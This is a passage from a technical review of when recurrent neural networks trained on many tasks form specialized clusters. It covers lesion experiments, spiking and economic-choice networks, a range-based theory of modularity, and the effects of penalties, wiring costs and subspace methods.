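In a network that had learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti (which requires a response away from the remembered stimulus), the two tasks used the same ring for memory. During the stimulus, the rule sent the state toward different fixed points in the two tasks. After that, the state's position on the ring depended on the direction of the upcoming response. For a stimulus on the left, the network would store "left" in MemoryPro and "right" in MemoryAnti. The network therefore reverses the direction only once, during the stimulus, and can then hold it in memory the same way for both tasks.

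### Why a lesion can damage one motif and spare another

The equation for fixed points also shows what a lesion can change. Before the lesion, the remaining units *R* receive an input *W*(*R*,*S*) *r*(*S*) from the units *S* that will be silenced, where *r*(*S*) is the activity of those units and *W*(*R*,*S*) contains the weights from *S* to *R*. If *r*(*S*) is zero at a fixed point, this input is also zero, so the remaining units keep the same fixed point after the lesion. If *r*(*S*) is small, the fixed point moves a little. For example, a unit with an activity of 0.02 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 contributes 0.01 to the unit that receives it.

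But low variance alone doesn't guarantee this. A unit with a constant activity of 1 contributes a steady 0.5 through the same weight. Silencing it is like changing the biases of the other units, which can shift their fixed points or abolish them. Modular damage therefore requires units to be nearly silent when their motif is not in use, or at least for their steady activity to have little effect on the rest of the network. The penalty on high activity that Driscoll and colleagues used in training makes silence more likely.

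They checked the explanation on a network with 128 Softplus units and 15 tasks. They silenced a cluster for the whole trial and measured performance on every task. They then searched for the lesioned network's fixed points to compare them with those of the original network. Their six examples cover six motifs. In the table, the IntegrationModality tasks require a response toward the stronger of two successive stimuli in the named modality, and ReactCategoryPro requires a response if two successive stimuli come from the same half of the circle.

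| Motif | Clusters silenced | Example of damaged dynamics | Example of spared dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed response | c | Responses in MemoryPro and MemoryAnti | Stimulus periods of the same two tasks |
| Anti stimulus | f | MemoryAnti | MemoryPro |
| Modality 1 | g | IntegrationModality1 | IntegrationModality2 |
| Modality 2 | k | IntegrationModality2 | IntegrationModality1 |
| Category memory | t and u | ReactCategoryPro | IntegrationModality1 |
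| Continuous memory | a and b | IntegrationModality1 | ReactCategoryPro |

The lesion of cluster c is the most instructive because it affected two stages of the same trial differently. It impaired only the tasks with a delayed response. During the stimulus, the state of the lesioned network still moved to roughly the same fixed point as before. During the response period, however, the fixed points barely rotated into the directions that the output weights read out. The network took in the stimulus almost normally but could not turn what it had stored into a response, a distinction that can't be seen in a score for the whole task.

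The two modality lesions form a double dissociation, and so do the two memory lesions. The memory lesions are more interesting because the tasks require the network to store different things. In a category task, the network needs to store only which half of the circle the first stimulus was in, and it does this with two separate stable states. In the integration tasks, it stores a direction on a ring. Lesioning the units for one kind of memory left the other kind working, so the network had no single general-purpose memory.

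The anti lesion's effect on performance is weaker evidence by itself. The lesion impaired responses away from a stimulus and spared responses toward it, but none of the six lesions did the reverse, so responding away may just be harder and therefore impaired first. The fixed points count against this explanation, because they hardly changed in any period of MemoryPro but changed markedly in MemoryAnti, so the lesion didn't weaken the network generally.

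All six examples come from one network, and the two memory lesions each removed a pair of clusters, so clusters and motifs don't match exactly. Driscoll and colleagues also note that their tasks left out some kinds of dynamics. None required a rhythm or a response at a learned time, for which a network may need a repeating cycle of states instead of fixed points.

### Shared computations and the exceptions

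The 15 tasks usually shared parts of the network's dynamics. The two category tasks, one of which requires a response when the categories match and the other when they differ, used the same pair of stable states for memory and the same unstable fixed point to push the state away from the boundary between the categories. Several tasks that required memory for a direction used the same ring. Tasks with little in common did not share these structures. For example, DelayAnti requires a response away from the stimulus after a signal, while ReactPro requires an immediate response toward it. When Driscoll and colleagues changed the rule for one into the rule for the other, the relevant fixed point jumped, and the activity in the two tasks occupied largely separate directions.

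Small networks might share motifs because they don't have enough units to build a separate one for each task. To test this, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks that were nearly ten times larger and had no noise in their inputs or units. To their surprise, these networks still shared motifs, so a shortage of units is evidently not the main reason for sharing. The researchers suggest that the networks learn the structure of the tasks, which are built from common parts, and that the way gradient descent adjusts weights may also favour reuse. The test examined fixed points rather than lesions, so it doesn't show whether large networks assign shared computations to equally neat clusters of units.

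Three of the 15 tasks had a period that did not group with any period of another task. One was ReactAnti, in which the network must respond away from a stimulus as soon as it appears. The others were ReactMatch2Sample and ReactNonMatch2Sample, in which the network compares the exact direction of a new stimulus with that of a remembered one. It must respond at once if the directions are the same in the first task, or opposite in the second. The same exceptions appeared in networks with other settings. These three tasks depended on private units only during the period with the unusual computation.

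Retraining provides a check without lesions. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on some tasks, froze every weight, and then taught them one new task by adjusting only the weights from its new rule input. The networks therefore had to learn the task without changing the connections among their units. Networks that already knew DelayAnti, which supplies the reversal, and MemoryPro, which supplies the memory, learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks that already knew all 14 other tasks. Networks that had learned only tasks without a reversal were slow and unreliable, and untrained networks did no better.

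The two sample-matching tasks did not transfer well. A network with frozen connections could not learn them as well as one that could change all its weights. Networks learned ReactAnti easily either way, so having a motif of its own doesn't make a task hard to learn.

Matching tasks were also the exception in the 20-task network. When Wang's group combined rule inputs, Anti + (Dly Go − Go) made the network perform Dly Anti well, but the analogous combination DMC + (DNMS − DNMC) did not make it perform DMS, the task of responding when two directions match. The two studies used somewhat different tasks and tests, but both found that the networks could not match exact directions by combining components of other tasks.

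These results suggest that a lesion would remove a single ability and leave the rest intact only if that ability included a computation that nothing else in the network's training required. If the same holds for a concealed policy, the policy would have units of its own only if it required such a computation, even if it were a separate behaviour.

### A network of spiking neurons

The units described so far have smoothly varying activity, while real neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes. Pugavko, Maslennikov and Nekorkin (2023) repeated the lesion experiment with spiking units in *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks*. Each unit has a voltage that rises with its input. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the unit emits a spike and the voltage resets. Each spike also adds to a slower adaptation variable, which makes further spikes less likely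 and fades over about two seconds. This slow variable was important for memory. During a delay, differences between remembered stimuli were visible in the adaptation variables but not in the voltages.

The network had 256 neurons and learned six types of task in two modalities each, for 12 tasks in total. Three types required a choice based on comparing a signal with a threshold, making the same comparison while ignoring a second signal, or comparing two signals separated by a delay. The other three required the network to reproduce the size of a signal on cue, immediately, or after a delay. There were no Anti or matching tasks.

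Pugavko and colleagues grouped neurons by their average firing rates in each task instead of by task variance, so the grouping reflected steady firing as well as responses to the stimulus. It had two main branches. The larger contained weakly active neurons that fired about equally in all tasks, and the other contained distinct clusters that fired more in particular tasks.

They then tested each cluster in two ways. In the first test they cut its outgoing connections, as Wang's group had, which shows whether the network needs the cluster. In the second they left it as the only active cluster and cut off the input from all the others, which shows whether it is sufficient on its own. A cluster may be necessary but not sufficient, for example if it can hold a stimulus in memory but not produce a response.

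The lesions were less tidy than in the earlier networks. Pugavko and colleagues sort the tasks into those that depend on one cluster, on several, or on all of them:

- One of the delayed tasks depended heavily on cluster 13.
- In one of the simple tasks, lesions of different clusters did similar amounts of damage, so no cluster stood out.
- The loss of cluster 1 caused the largest change in every task but one. The paper gives a reaction-time task as the exception, although it elsewhere uses the same task as an example of strong dependence on cluster 1.

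The same task could also depend on different clusters in its two modalities, even though the versions are equivalent.

Cluster 1 also performed better alone than any other cluster did, and Pugavko and colleagues call its performance satisfactory by comparison. They conclude that it contains the neurons with the most mixed selectivity. It seems to have been a general-purpose core that the specialized clusters added to.

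This replication supports part of the original result, since lesions again had uneven effects across tasks in a network with very different units. But few of the deficits were confined to one family of tasks, and the largest effect came from lesioning a cluster involved in nearly every task. Spiking may not explain the difference, because the network's 12 tasks were also more alike than the original 20 and the clusters were based on firing rates. The training procedure also affected how neurons were divided among tasks. When training penalized firing rates above 30 spikes per second, as it did for the lesioned network, nearly all the neurons took part in every task. Without the penalty, the networks needed about 600 neurons, roughly half of which stayed silent, and the active ones divided clearly into a sensory part and a motor part.

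### A network for economic choices

In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Aldo Battista, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and Xiao-Jing Wang moved further from the original tasks by training networks to choose between goods, such as a large amount of a less valuable good and a small amount of a more valuable one. An offer's value was the good's worth per unit multiplied by the quantity offered and the probability of receiving it. The networks received only the quantity and probability as inputs, so they had to learn each good's worth from rewards.

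Battista and colleagues trained 20 networks of 256 ReLU units, of which 80% were excitatory and 20% inhibitory. An excitatory unit could only raise the activity of the units it connected to, and an inhibitory unit could only lower it, as is roughly true of neurons in the cortex. Instead of showing the networks the correct output, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. All 20 networks learned five tasks:

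- Standard: choose between two goods that differ in quantity.
- Risky: choose between two goods that differ in quantity and probability.
- Bundles: choose between two pairs of goods.
- Ternary: choose among three goods.
- Sequential: choose between two goods that appear one after the other, with a delay between them.

The trained networks completed more than 99% of trials without responding too early, and picked the most valuable offer in more than 90% of those.

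Battista and colleagues silenced the shared and specialized clusters of one representative network, one at a time, and measured how many trials the network completed and how often it chose correctly on those trials. Silencing the shared cluster severely impaired all five tasks. The ternary and sequential clusters showed a double dissociation. Silencing the ternary cluster selectively impaired the choice among three goods, and silencing the sequential cluster impaired the choice across a delay but left the other tasks largely intact.

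The specialized clusters correspond to what is unusual about their tasks. In choices between two options, the population's activity varied along about two main dimensions, which represented the value of the chosen offer and the choice. In the ternary task, it varied along about three. The sequential task requires the network to remember the first offer, and the network's activity during this task's rule cue occupied directions nearly perpendicular to those of the other tasks. The standard, risky and bundles tasks involve neither a third option nor memory, and they had no cluster of their own. So five tasks produced only two specialized clusters, for the same reason that 20 tasks had produced fewer than 20.

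Networks trained on only one task also show the same division of labour. Those trained only on the ternary task could immediately perform the standard and risky tasks, which do not require its extra component, with high accuracy. Those trained only on the standard task failed badly at the sequential task, which requires a component they had never learned.

Battista and colleagues lesioned clusters in only one network, but they made other lesions in every network. When they removed all the recurrent connections, the networks could no longer choose, but the units still carried information about the values of the offers. The networks therefore compute values mainly through the input weights and compare them through the recurrent connections. Every task needs both steps, and silencing clusters of units could not have separated them, because the same units receive the inputs and take part in the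 comparison.

The researchers also silenced units according to what they responded to during the risky task. In the shared comparison circuit, excitatory units that favour one option drive inhibitory units, which suppress the excitatory units that favour the other. Silencing the inhibitory choice units, or the excitatory units that tracked the value of the chosen offer, reduced accuracy at least as much as silencing the excitatory choice units, whose activity most plainly resembled a decision.

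## Why do clusters appear in some networks and not in others?

The networks in the lesion experiments divided their units by task, but not every network does. To find out which design choices matter, Wang's group trained 256 networks on the 20 tasks, one for every combination of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Activation function | Softplus, ReLU, Tanh, ReTanh |
| Architecture | Plain recurrent network, gated recurrent network |
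| Starting weights among the units | Scaled identity matrix, random orthogonal matrix |
| Penalty on the size of weights | None, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ |
| Penalty on activity | None, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ |

ReTanh is max(tanh(*x*), 0), so it is zero for negative inputs and levels off at 1 for large positive ones. In a gated network, each unit has two extra signals, called gates. One sets how quickly the unit updates its activity, and the other sets how strongly it influences the other recurrent units.

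### The activation function

The number of clusters varied from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest values the search allowed. The activation function affected it more than the other four choices did. Among the networks that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of those with Softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with Tanh or ReTanh had only two. Since two was the minimum, these networks may have had no real clusters.

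Comparisons between pairs of tasks supported the same conclusion. The five pairs whose FTV histograms had very different shapes in Softplus networks typically each had a single narrow peak in gated Tanh networks, so the units in those networks took part about equally in both tasks. This matches the contrast Saha and colleagues found, although their Tanh networks did separate the tasks along rotated directions.

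None of the 64 plain recurrent networks with Tanh or ReTanh learned all 20 tasks, so the evidence about these two functions comes only from gated networks. Gated networks with Softplus or ReLU also formed clusters, so gates alone don't prevent them. But gates could make Tanh units look less specialized than they are. A gate can block a unit's influence on other units during one task while the unit's own activity keeps varying, and TV depends only on that activity.

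Wang's group left the reason for the difference open. ReTanh units cannot go negative, yet they behaved like Tanh units, so non-negativity alone does not explain it. Tanh and ReTanh units both have a maximum output of 1. This limits the signal each unit can carry, so a network of such units may have to spread each computation over many of them. This is a guess, since the sweep did not vary the maximum.

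### Learning tasks one after another

All the networks in the sweep trained on the tasks in random order. Adult animals usually learn one task after another, so Wang's group also trained ReLU networks on seven tasks in sequence, with 400,000 trials per task: Go, Dly Go, DM 1, DM 2, MultSen DM, Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. The group made the differences in stimulus strength ten times larger than before because the networks otherwise had trouble learning.

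Some of the networks also had protection against forgetting, in the form of a penalty for changing weights that earlier tasks relied on:

*L*(protect) = *c* Σ Ω(*k*) [ θ(*k*) − θ₀(*k*) ]²

Here θ(*k*) is the current value of weight *k*, θ₀(*k*) is its value at the end of the previous task, and Ω(*k*) is its importance. A weight is important if changing it during earlier tasks greatly reduced the network's errors relative to how far it moved. With *c* = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the loss if its importance is 5, but only 0.004 if its importance is 0.1. Training therefore mostly changes the weights that mattered little for earlier tasks.

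The protected networks remembered their earlier tasks much better but were slow to learn the two context-dependent ones. Their units also divided differently between those two tasks. The FTV histogram had strong peaks at both ends and in the middle without protection, but with protection only the middle peak was strong and the end peaks were minor.

The mixing in the protected networks probably came from the weights that earlier tasks had fixed in place. A network that can't change many of its weights has to solve a new task largely with the units and connections it already has, which makes it harder to form groups of units that serve only one task. In support of this, networks in which only some of the weights could change at all also had mainly single-peaked histograms. The order of the tasks can't be the whole explanation, because both sets of networks learned in sequence and only the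 protected ones became mixed. The networks also didn't learn Ctx DM 1 before Ctx DM 2, because the researchers interleaved the trials of these two tasks.

Wang's group compared these histograms with recordings from the frontal eye field, a brain area that helps control eye movements, in monkeys. The monkeys had trained for months on two tasks much like Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2, judging the motion or the colour of the same stimuli. The neurons' FTVs formed one broad hump, as in the protected networks. The group interprets this to mean that an adult brain doesn't necessarily develop the best circuit for a new task, because it also has to keep what it learned earlier.

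The resemblance is suggestive but not strong evidence. Noise in the recordings adds variance to both tasks, which pulls FTVs toward 0. A neuron with true TVs of 0.10 and 0 has an FTV of 1, but if noise adds 0.05 to both estimates, the FTV falls to 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Some recordings also combined the spikes of several neurons, which would make separate groups look mixed. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports more specialization in mice, which had separate subspaces of activity for processing stimuli and for holding memories, and reused them at different stages of one task.

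### A theory based on the range of variables

Some theorists have tried to derive when units should specialize from the cost of being active. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, study a network that encodes a list of variables *s* in the activities *z* of its units and then recovers the variables exactly:

*z* = *W*(in) *s* + *b*(in),  *s* = *W*(out) *z* + *b*(out),  *z* ≥ 0

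The optimal code in the theory is the one that satisfies these equations with the lowest energy, which is the average of the squared activities plus a penalty on the squared weights. A code is modular if each unit depends on at most one variable.

The requirement that activity never be negative is what makes the problem interesting. A variable that can be negative needs a bias to lift the unit's activity to zero or above, and the bias costs energy. Suppose *x* and *y* are uncorrelated variables with an average of 0, and each ranges from −1 to 1. A unit that encodes *x* alone must have an activity of *x* + 1. Its average squared activity is the variance of *x* plus 1², because the average of *x* is 0. Likewise, a mixed unit with activity *x* + *y* + *b* has an average squared activity equal to the variance of *x*, plus the variance of *y*, plus *b*². Both arrangements pay for the same variances,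 so the comparison comes down to the biases:

| Combinations that occur | Lowest value of *x* + *y* | Bias of the mixed unit | Its cost | Cost of two separate units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* can both be −1 at once | −2 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| *x* + *y* never falls below −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Separate units have a lower penalty than mixing in the first case and a higher one in the second. The two penalties are equal when the bias is √2, about 1.41.

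*x* and *y* can't both be recovered from a single mixed unit, so a complete code needs at least two units. One could encode (*x* + *y*)/√2 and the other (*x* − *y*)/√2. If all four combinations of extreme values occur, both units need a bias of √2, and the squared biases add up to 2 + 2 = 4. If *x* and *y* are never active together, at least one of them is 0 at any time. Neither *x* + *y* nor *x* − *y* then falls below −1, so both units need a bias of only 1/√2. The squared biases add up to ½ + ½ = 1, which is half the total for separate units. Variables that are never active together therefore belong to the second row of the table.

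Separate units still win when *x* and *y* are correlated, provided both can be −1 at once. If the average of *xy* is *c*, the mixed unit's cost becomes *b*² + 2*c*. Here *b* is 2, so the cost is 4 + 2*c*. This would fall to 2, the cost of separate units, only if *c* were −1, but then *x* and *y* would always be opposites and could never both be −1. Earlier theory had shown that statistically independent variables should get separate units. Dorrell and colleagues show that correlated variables should too, as long as all the extreme combinations occur, however rarely.

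The full theorem covers any number of variables and any mixture of them. With the averages subtracted, and each variable's sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from 0 than its highest, the best code is modular if and only if every mixture with weights *w*(*j*) satisfies

[ min Σ *w*(*j*) *s*(*j*) ]² + Σ *w*(*j*) *w*(*k*) ⟨*s*(*j*) *s*(*k*)⟩ > Σ [ *w*(*j*) min *s*(*j*) ]²

The middle sum runs over pairs of different variables, and the angle brackets stand for an average over the data. The left side is the mixed unit's penalty and the right side is the penalty after splitting it up, with the variances left out of both. The two sides are equal if the unit encodes only one variable. The penalty on weights is left out because it never favours mixing. For a given strength of encoding, it is lowest when the variables occupy perpendicular directions in the space of activities, as they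 always do in a modular code.

The condition can also be stated geometrically. In the example with *x* and *y*, each combination that occurs is a point, and the best code is modular if a rubber band stretched around all the points encloses a circle of radius 1. The band is a square that encloses the circle when all four corners occur, but a diamond that cuts inside the circle when *x* and *y* are never active together. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one point from a corner turned a modular code into a mixed one.

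### Tests of the range theory

The theorem applies only to linear networks, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendencies in nonlinear ones. In one experiment, each image contained a single bright pixel. A network with ReLU units had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within the region. When region and position were independent, the units specialized in one or the other. Removing combinations from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid made the units mix the two, while removing the diagonal did not. When the researchers dropped the energy penalties and the ban on negative activity, the units failed to specialize even if region and position were independent.

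In another experiment, recurrent ReLU networks had to produce two oscillations. The units separated the oscillations unless one frequency was a whole multiple of the other. This exception fits the theory. For example, cos 2*t* is +1 whenever cos *t* is −1, so the two signals never reach their minimums at the same time.

The theory may also explain a disagreement between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that are active at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. One experiment found that the cells kept a purely spatial code when rewards were present, and the other found that their firing patterns warped toward the rewards. In the second experiment, rewards could appear only at fixed places, so many combinations of location and reward never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast by training linear recurrent networks to track both position and reward. Separate units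 encoded location and reward when at least some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but units mixed the two when every room had rewards in fixed places.

Their work gives another reason to be cautious when recordings appear to show mixed selectivity. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. But an experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the units encoding the third had mixed selectivity, because the third object's position was correlated with the positions of the other two.

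One weakness of the theory is that it assumes perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a million trials can rule out mixing just as a common combination can. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network trade some accuracy for lower energy use, it ignored very rare combinations.

### How a rule cue could change the result

The range theory is about variables, but its logic extends to tasks. Suppose *x* varies only in task A and *y* only in task B. Since a network performs one task at a time, *x* and *y* are never active together, so the theory should favor mixed units. Wang's group found the opposite in Softplus and ReLU networks. However, the prediction is an inference from the linear model, not one of its theorems, and it leaves out the rule input.

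A cue that can switch units off may remove the advantage of mixing. In the example, each separate unit's bias uses energy even during the task in which its variable stays at 0. If the rule input removes the bias when the unit isn't needed, the unit for *x* has an activity of *x* + 1 in task A and 0 in task B. If both tasks are equally common, the average energy used by its bias falls from 1 to ½. The biases of the two separate units then use 1 in total, the same as in the mixed code. Neither arrangement now has an advantage in the energy needed for activity, so other pressures, such as interference between the tasks, could determine which one appears.

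Rectification matters when the irrelevant stimulus keeps varying, as in Ctx DM 2, where the network has to ignore the first modality. A constant rule input shifts a linear unit's activity but doesn't change its variance, so a linear unit that encodes the first modality would have the same TV in Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. In a ReLU unit, a sufficiently negative rule input keeps the summed input below zero for every stimulus, so the unit's activity stops varying. The circuit that Wang's group traced for these two tasks silences units in this way.

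A rule input can also flatten a Tanh unit's response by driving it to −1 or +1, but the unit then sends a strong constant signal to every unit it connects to, while a silenced ReLU unit sends nothing. This could be one reason Tanh networks don't divide their units by task. It can't explain the ReTanh networks, whose units a rule could silence completely. An explanation based on saving energy doesn't fit the sweep well either, since the penalty on activity had little effect on the number of clusters. The range theory and rule cues together explain at most part of the pattern.

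### Clusters without connections

*Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints* (Khona, Chandra and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that input weights alone can produce clusters. In that study, a pool of units, each connected only to itself, learned the 20 tasks faster than a fully connected network with the same number of units and reached the same final performance. The pool's units still formed 12 clusters by task variance, although none of them could influence another.

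The clusters must therefore have come from the input weights and the units' self-connections. Khona and colleagues compared the rule-input weights for the 20 tasks and found that tasks in the same family had similar weights. They call shared inputs a fundamental confound for task variance, because units can have similar task variances without belonging to the same recurrent circuit. *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks* (2023) similarly suggests that groups of units with correlated activity may arise partly from uneven input projections.

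An unconnected pool can do the 20 tasks because they require little more than adding and remembering. A unit with a self-connection of about 1 keeps a running total of its inputs, while a unit with a self-connection near 0 mainly reflects its current input. The trained pool contained both kinds. Silencing the units with large self-connections reduced performance to chance on every task except RT Go and RT Anti, which need no memory, while silencing those with small self-connections did not impair performance. The most important division in this pool was thus between units that retain past inputs and units that don't, a difference that task variances do not measure directly.

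Khona and colleagues also created harder tasks. In some, the correct direction shifts by an amount that depends on the delay's length, and in others the response has to drift steadily around the circle. A pool of unconnected units could not get above 50% on the enlarged set of 84 tasks, even with about six times as many units as the original 20 tasks required. Clusters in a network that has learned these harder tasks would be better evidence of an organized recurrent circuit.

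The need to respond differently in different contexts may itself encourage specialization. Johnston and Fusi studied this in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, aiming to reconcile experiments that found specialized neurons with others that did not. Single units in their artificial networks specialized in subsets of the variables the whole network represented. This agrees with the private groups of units that Wang and colleagues found for Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2.

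### Penalties that remove weights

Training can also encourage specialization by penalizing connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained feedforward networks with three layers of 300 ReLU units on pairs of seven-digit binary numbers, *a* and *b*. Each network had to compute five results at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). The networks received no rule input, and each result had its own set of output units.

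Shi and colleagues looked for specialization among weights instead of units. They set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much each of the five results changed. For each result, they selected the most influential quarter of the weights in each layer, leaving out any with no influence. They then silenced all the other weights, which tested whether the selected ones were sufficient for that result but not whether they were necessary. The network kept much of its accuracy on that result and did worse on the others.

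Shi and colleagues measured specialization with a score that is 0 if a weight influences all five results equally and 1 if it influences only one. A weight that affects two results equally and the others not at all scores 0.375. A layer's score is an average over the selected weights that counts the influential ones more heavily. After training without a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the median scores for the three layers were 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277. With a penalty of strength 1, the scores of the second and third layers rose to 0.440 and 0.481. At a strength of 5, the third layer reached 0.883, so most of the important influence there was nearly confined to one result. Doubling that strength produced no further increase.

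The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialized throughout. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several tasks can share, and that later layers transform these features so that the tasks are easier to separate. The later layers are also closer to the outputs, which were separate for each result from the start.

The form of the penalty made a difference too. A penalty on |*w*|^γ treats concentrated and spread-out weights differently depending on γ. Compare one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5, which could pass on the same total signal:

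| Penalty | One weight of 1 | Two weights of 0.5 | Cheaper arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | One weight |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| γ = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Two weights |

A penalty with γ = 2 also pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights in place. With γ = 1, the push stays constant and can reduce a weight to zero. In the experiments, γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 gave small, specialized sets of weights. With γ = 2, the sets were larger and less specialized, and they preserved less accuracy on their own task.

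In the sweep of 256 networks, penalizing the absolute size of weights had little effect on the number of clusters. This does not necessarily contradict these results, because the nominal penalties in the two studies differed by a factor of at least a thousand and applied to different loss functions, which makes even the nominal values hard to compare. A network can also have specialized weights without specialized units, because a unit that serves several tasks may pass its signal to each of them through a different connection.

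Shi and colleagues found similar selectivity with logical rules, with images of handwritten digits and in a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. But in each case they had defined the tasks in advance and given each one its own outputs. A network whose tasks are not labelled this way might not divide its weights so neatly.

### Wiring costs

Long connections take up space and energy in a brain, so several researchers have asked whether the need to limit wiring creates specialized groups. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues distinguish functional modules, whose units have similar activity and work on the same subtask, from anatomical modules, whose units are also close together and strongly connected. They write that ordinary recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared parts can have functional modules but lack anatomical ones. They also note that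 functional modules can disappear when the correlations among the inputs change, because the modules may depend more on the inputs than on the wiring.

Liu and colleagues' training method gives each unit a position in space and penalizes longer connections more. For example, if the penalty is the weight times the distance, the penalty for a weight of 0.5 is 0.5 between units one step apart and 2 between units four steps apart. The method also swaps the positions of units, which can shorten the wiring without changing what the network computes. They applied it to the 20 tasks and to the harder tasks of Khona and colleagues, and found that functional and anatomical modules emerged together.

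The distance penalty may not be enough to produce modules without the swaps. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman point out that two studies of connection costs each needed an additional technique before modules appeared. They consider it an open question whether simple, natural principles alone can produce modules.

### Limited capacity and growing networks

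Specialization might help a network with few units make good use of them. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks of different sizes on 3 to 20 of the tasks that Wang's group introduced. They measured modularity by dividing the units into groups, adding up the strength of the recurrent connections within groups, and subtracting the amount expected by chance given how strongly each unit sends and receives signals.

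Modularity increased with the number of tasks in networks of 25 or 16 units, but had no apparent relation to it in networks of 64 or 32 units. The smaller networks also performed worse, so the effect appeared where the tasks exceeded what the network could learn well. The clusters that task variance reveals can't require a shortage of units, because Wang's group found them in networks with 256 units.

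Wu and Gu also compared growing networks with fixed ones, all with 84 units. The growing networks started without recurrent connections and gained 10 after every 500 batches of training until they had 800, while the fixed networks had all 800 from the start. The growing networks became more modular whether the researchers placed connections at random, favoured short ones or combined the two rules.

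A fuller study by Wu and colleagues, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, compares networks that learn a single task, many tasks at once, or many tasks introduced incrementally. Incremental learning produced the most modular networks, which also lost less performance when the researchers removed some connections. By contrast, the protected networks of Wang's group became more mixed when they learned tasks in sequence. The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues measured how the units were connected, while Wang's group measured how their activity varied. Activity can form clear clusters even without connections between units, as it did in the unconnected pool of Khona and colleagues.

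Béna and Goodman started with networks whose wiring was already modular and tested whether the modules specialized. They often didn't, and specialization required an environment with features that could be meaningfully separated. It emerged mainly when resources were very limited. It also changed over time, depending on when information passed between the modules and how much could pass at once. The networks were small, the tasks were simple, and the size of the effects depended on the architecture. Still, the results suggest that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, and that a group of units may be specialized at only some moments of a trial.

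## Can a network be modular when no single unit is specialized?

A network could keep its tasks separate even if every unit takes part in all of them, provided the tasks use different patterns of activity. Driscoll and colleagues argue that Tanh networks work this way, with clusters that do not correspond to individual units.

The evidence comes from correlating the units' variances in one task period with their variances in another, which Driscoll and colleagues did for each pair of periods. This can reveal a shared pattern of activity even when it is spread over many units. If activity varies in the same way in two periods, every unit has the same variance in both, so the correlation is 1 however the pattern is rotated. Periods with different patterns usually correlate less. The researchers then compared tables of these correlations across 48 combinations of settings, with three networks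 for each. The tables from trained networks, including those with Tanh, resembled one another more than they resembled the tables from untrained networks.

The Tanh networks therefore grouped similar computations much as the other networks did. But these are groups of task periods, and the study lesioned clusters only in a Softplus network. The correlations alone don't show that a Tanh network could lose one computation and keep another.

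Driscoll and colleagues also suggest why the groups line up with units in some networks. Motifs that might interfere with one another need perpendicular patterns of activity. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding the products gives zero. When activity can't be negative, neither can the products, so every product must be zero and no unit can be active in both patterns. Tanh units can have negative activity, so two patterns can be perpendicular even if the same units are active in both, as in (1, 1) and (1, −1).

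This account does not fit easily with the sweep by Wang's group, in which ReTanh networks formed few clusters even though their units never go negative. Driscoll and colleagues also trained ReTanh networks and report that networks with non-negative units had many variances close to zero. Wang's group measured the number of clusters, while Driscoll and colleagues measured the share of low variances, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

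### Three kinds of modularity

In October 2026, Saha and colleagues tested the claim about Tanh networks with lesions. They searched for a matrix *Q* that turns a network's activities *r* into three blocks of numbers:

*Q r* = [ *z*(A), *z*(B), *z*(rest) ]

Block A should contain what the network needs for task A, block B what it needs for task B, and the last block everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in the space of all the units' activities. A network has one of three kinds of modularity, depending on how much freedom *Q* needs to separate the tasks:

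- Unit-level modularity: *Q* only reorders the units, so each task has its own units.
- Orthogonal modularity: *Q* can rotate the axes, so each task has its own directions, at right angles to those of the other.
- Linear modularity: *Q* can also stretch and shear the space, so the directions for the two tasks can meet at other angles.

Reordering is a special case of rotation, which is a special case of a linear map, so a network that is modular in a stricter sense is also modular in the looser ones.

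A two-unit example shows what the linear kind adds. Suppose activity moves along (1, 0) in task A and along (1, 1) in task B. Removing everything along (1, 0) eliminates task A's activity, but also turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which removes half of task B's variance. A linear map can instead describe every state as some amount of (1, 0) plus some amount of (1, 1). Setting the first amount to zero removes task A's activity and leaves task B's unchanged.

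Such a map has to magnify differences between directions that are close together. The condition number measures this magnification as the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. It is 1 for a rotation, about 2.4 for directions of equal length at 45 degrees, and about 23 at 5 degrees. Saha and colleagues capped the condition number for the recurrent networks because a map without a limit could separate directions that hardly differ.

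### Fitting the map and lesioning a subspace

To find *Q*, the researchers collected a network's activity on trials of both tasks, along with the correct responses. They trained one linear readout to produce the correct response in task A from block A alone, and another to do the same for task B from block B. Training adjusted *Q* and both readouts together to minimize

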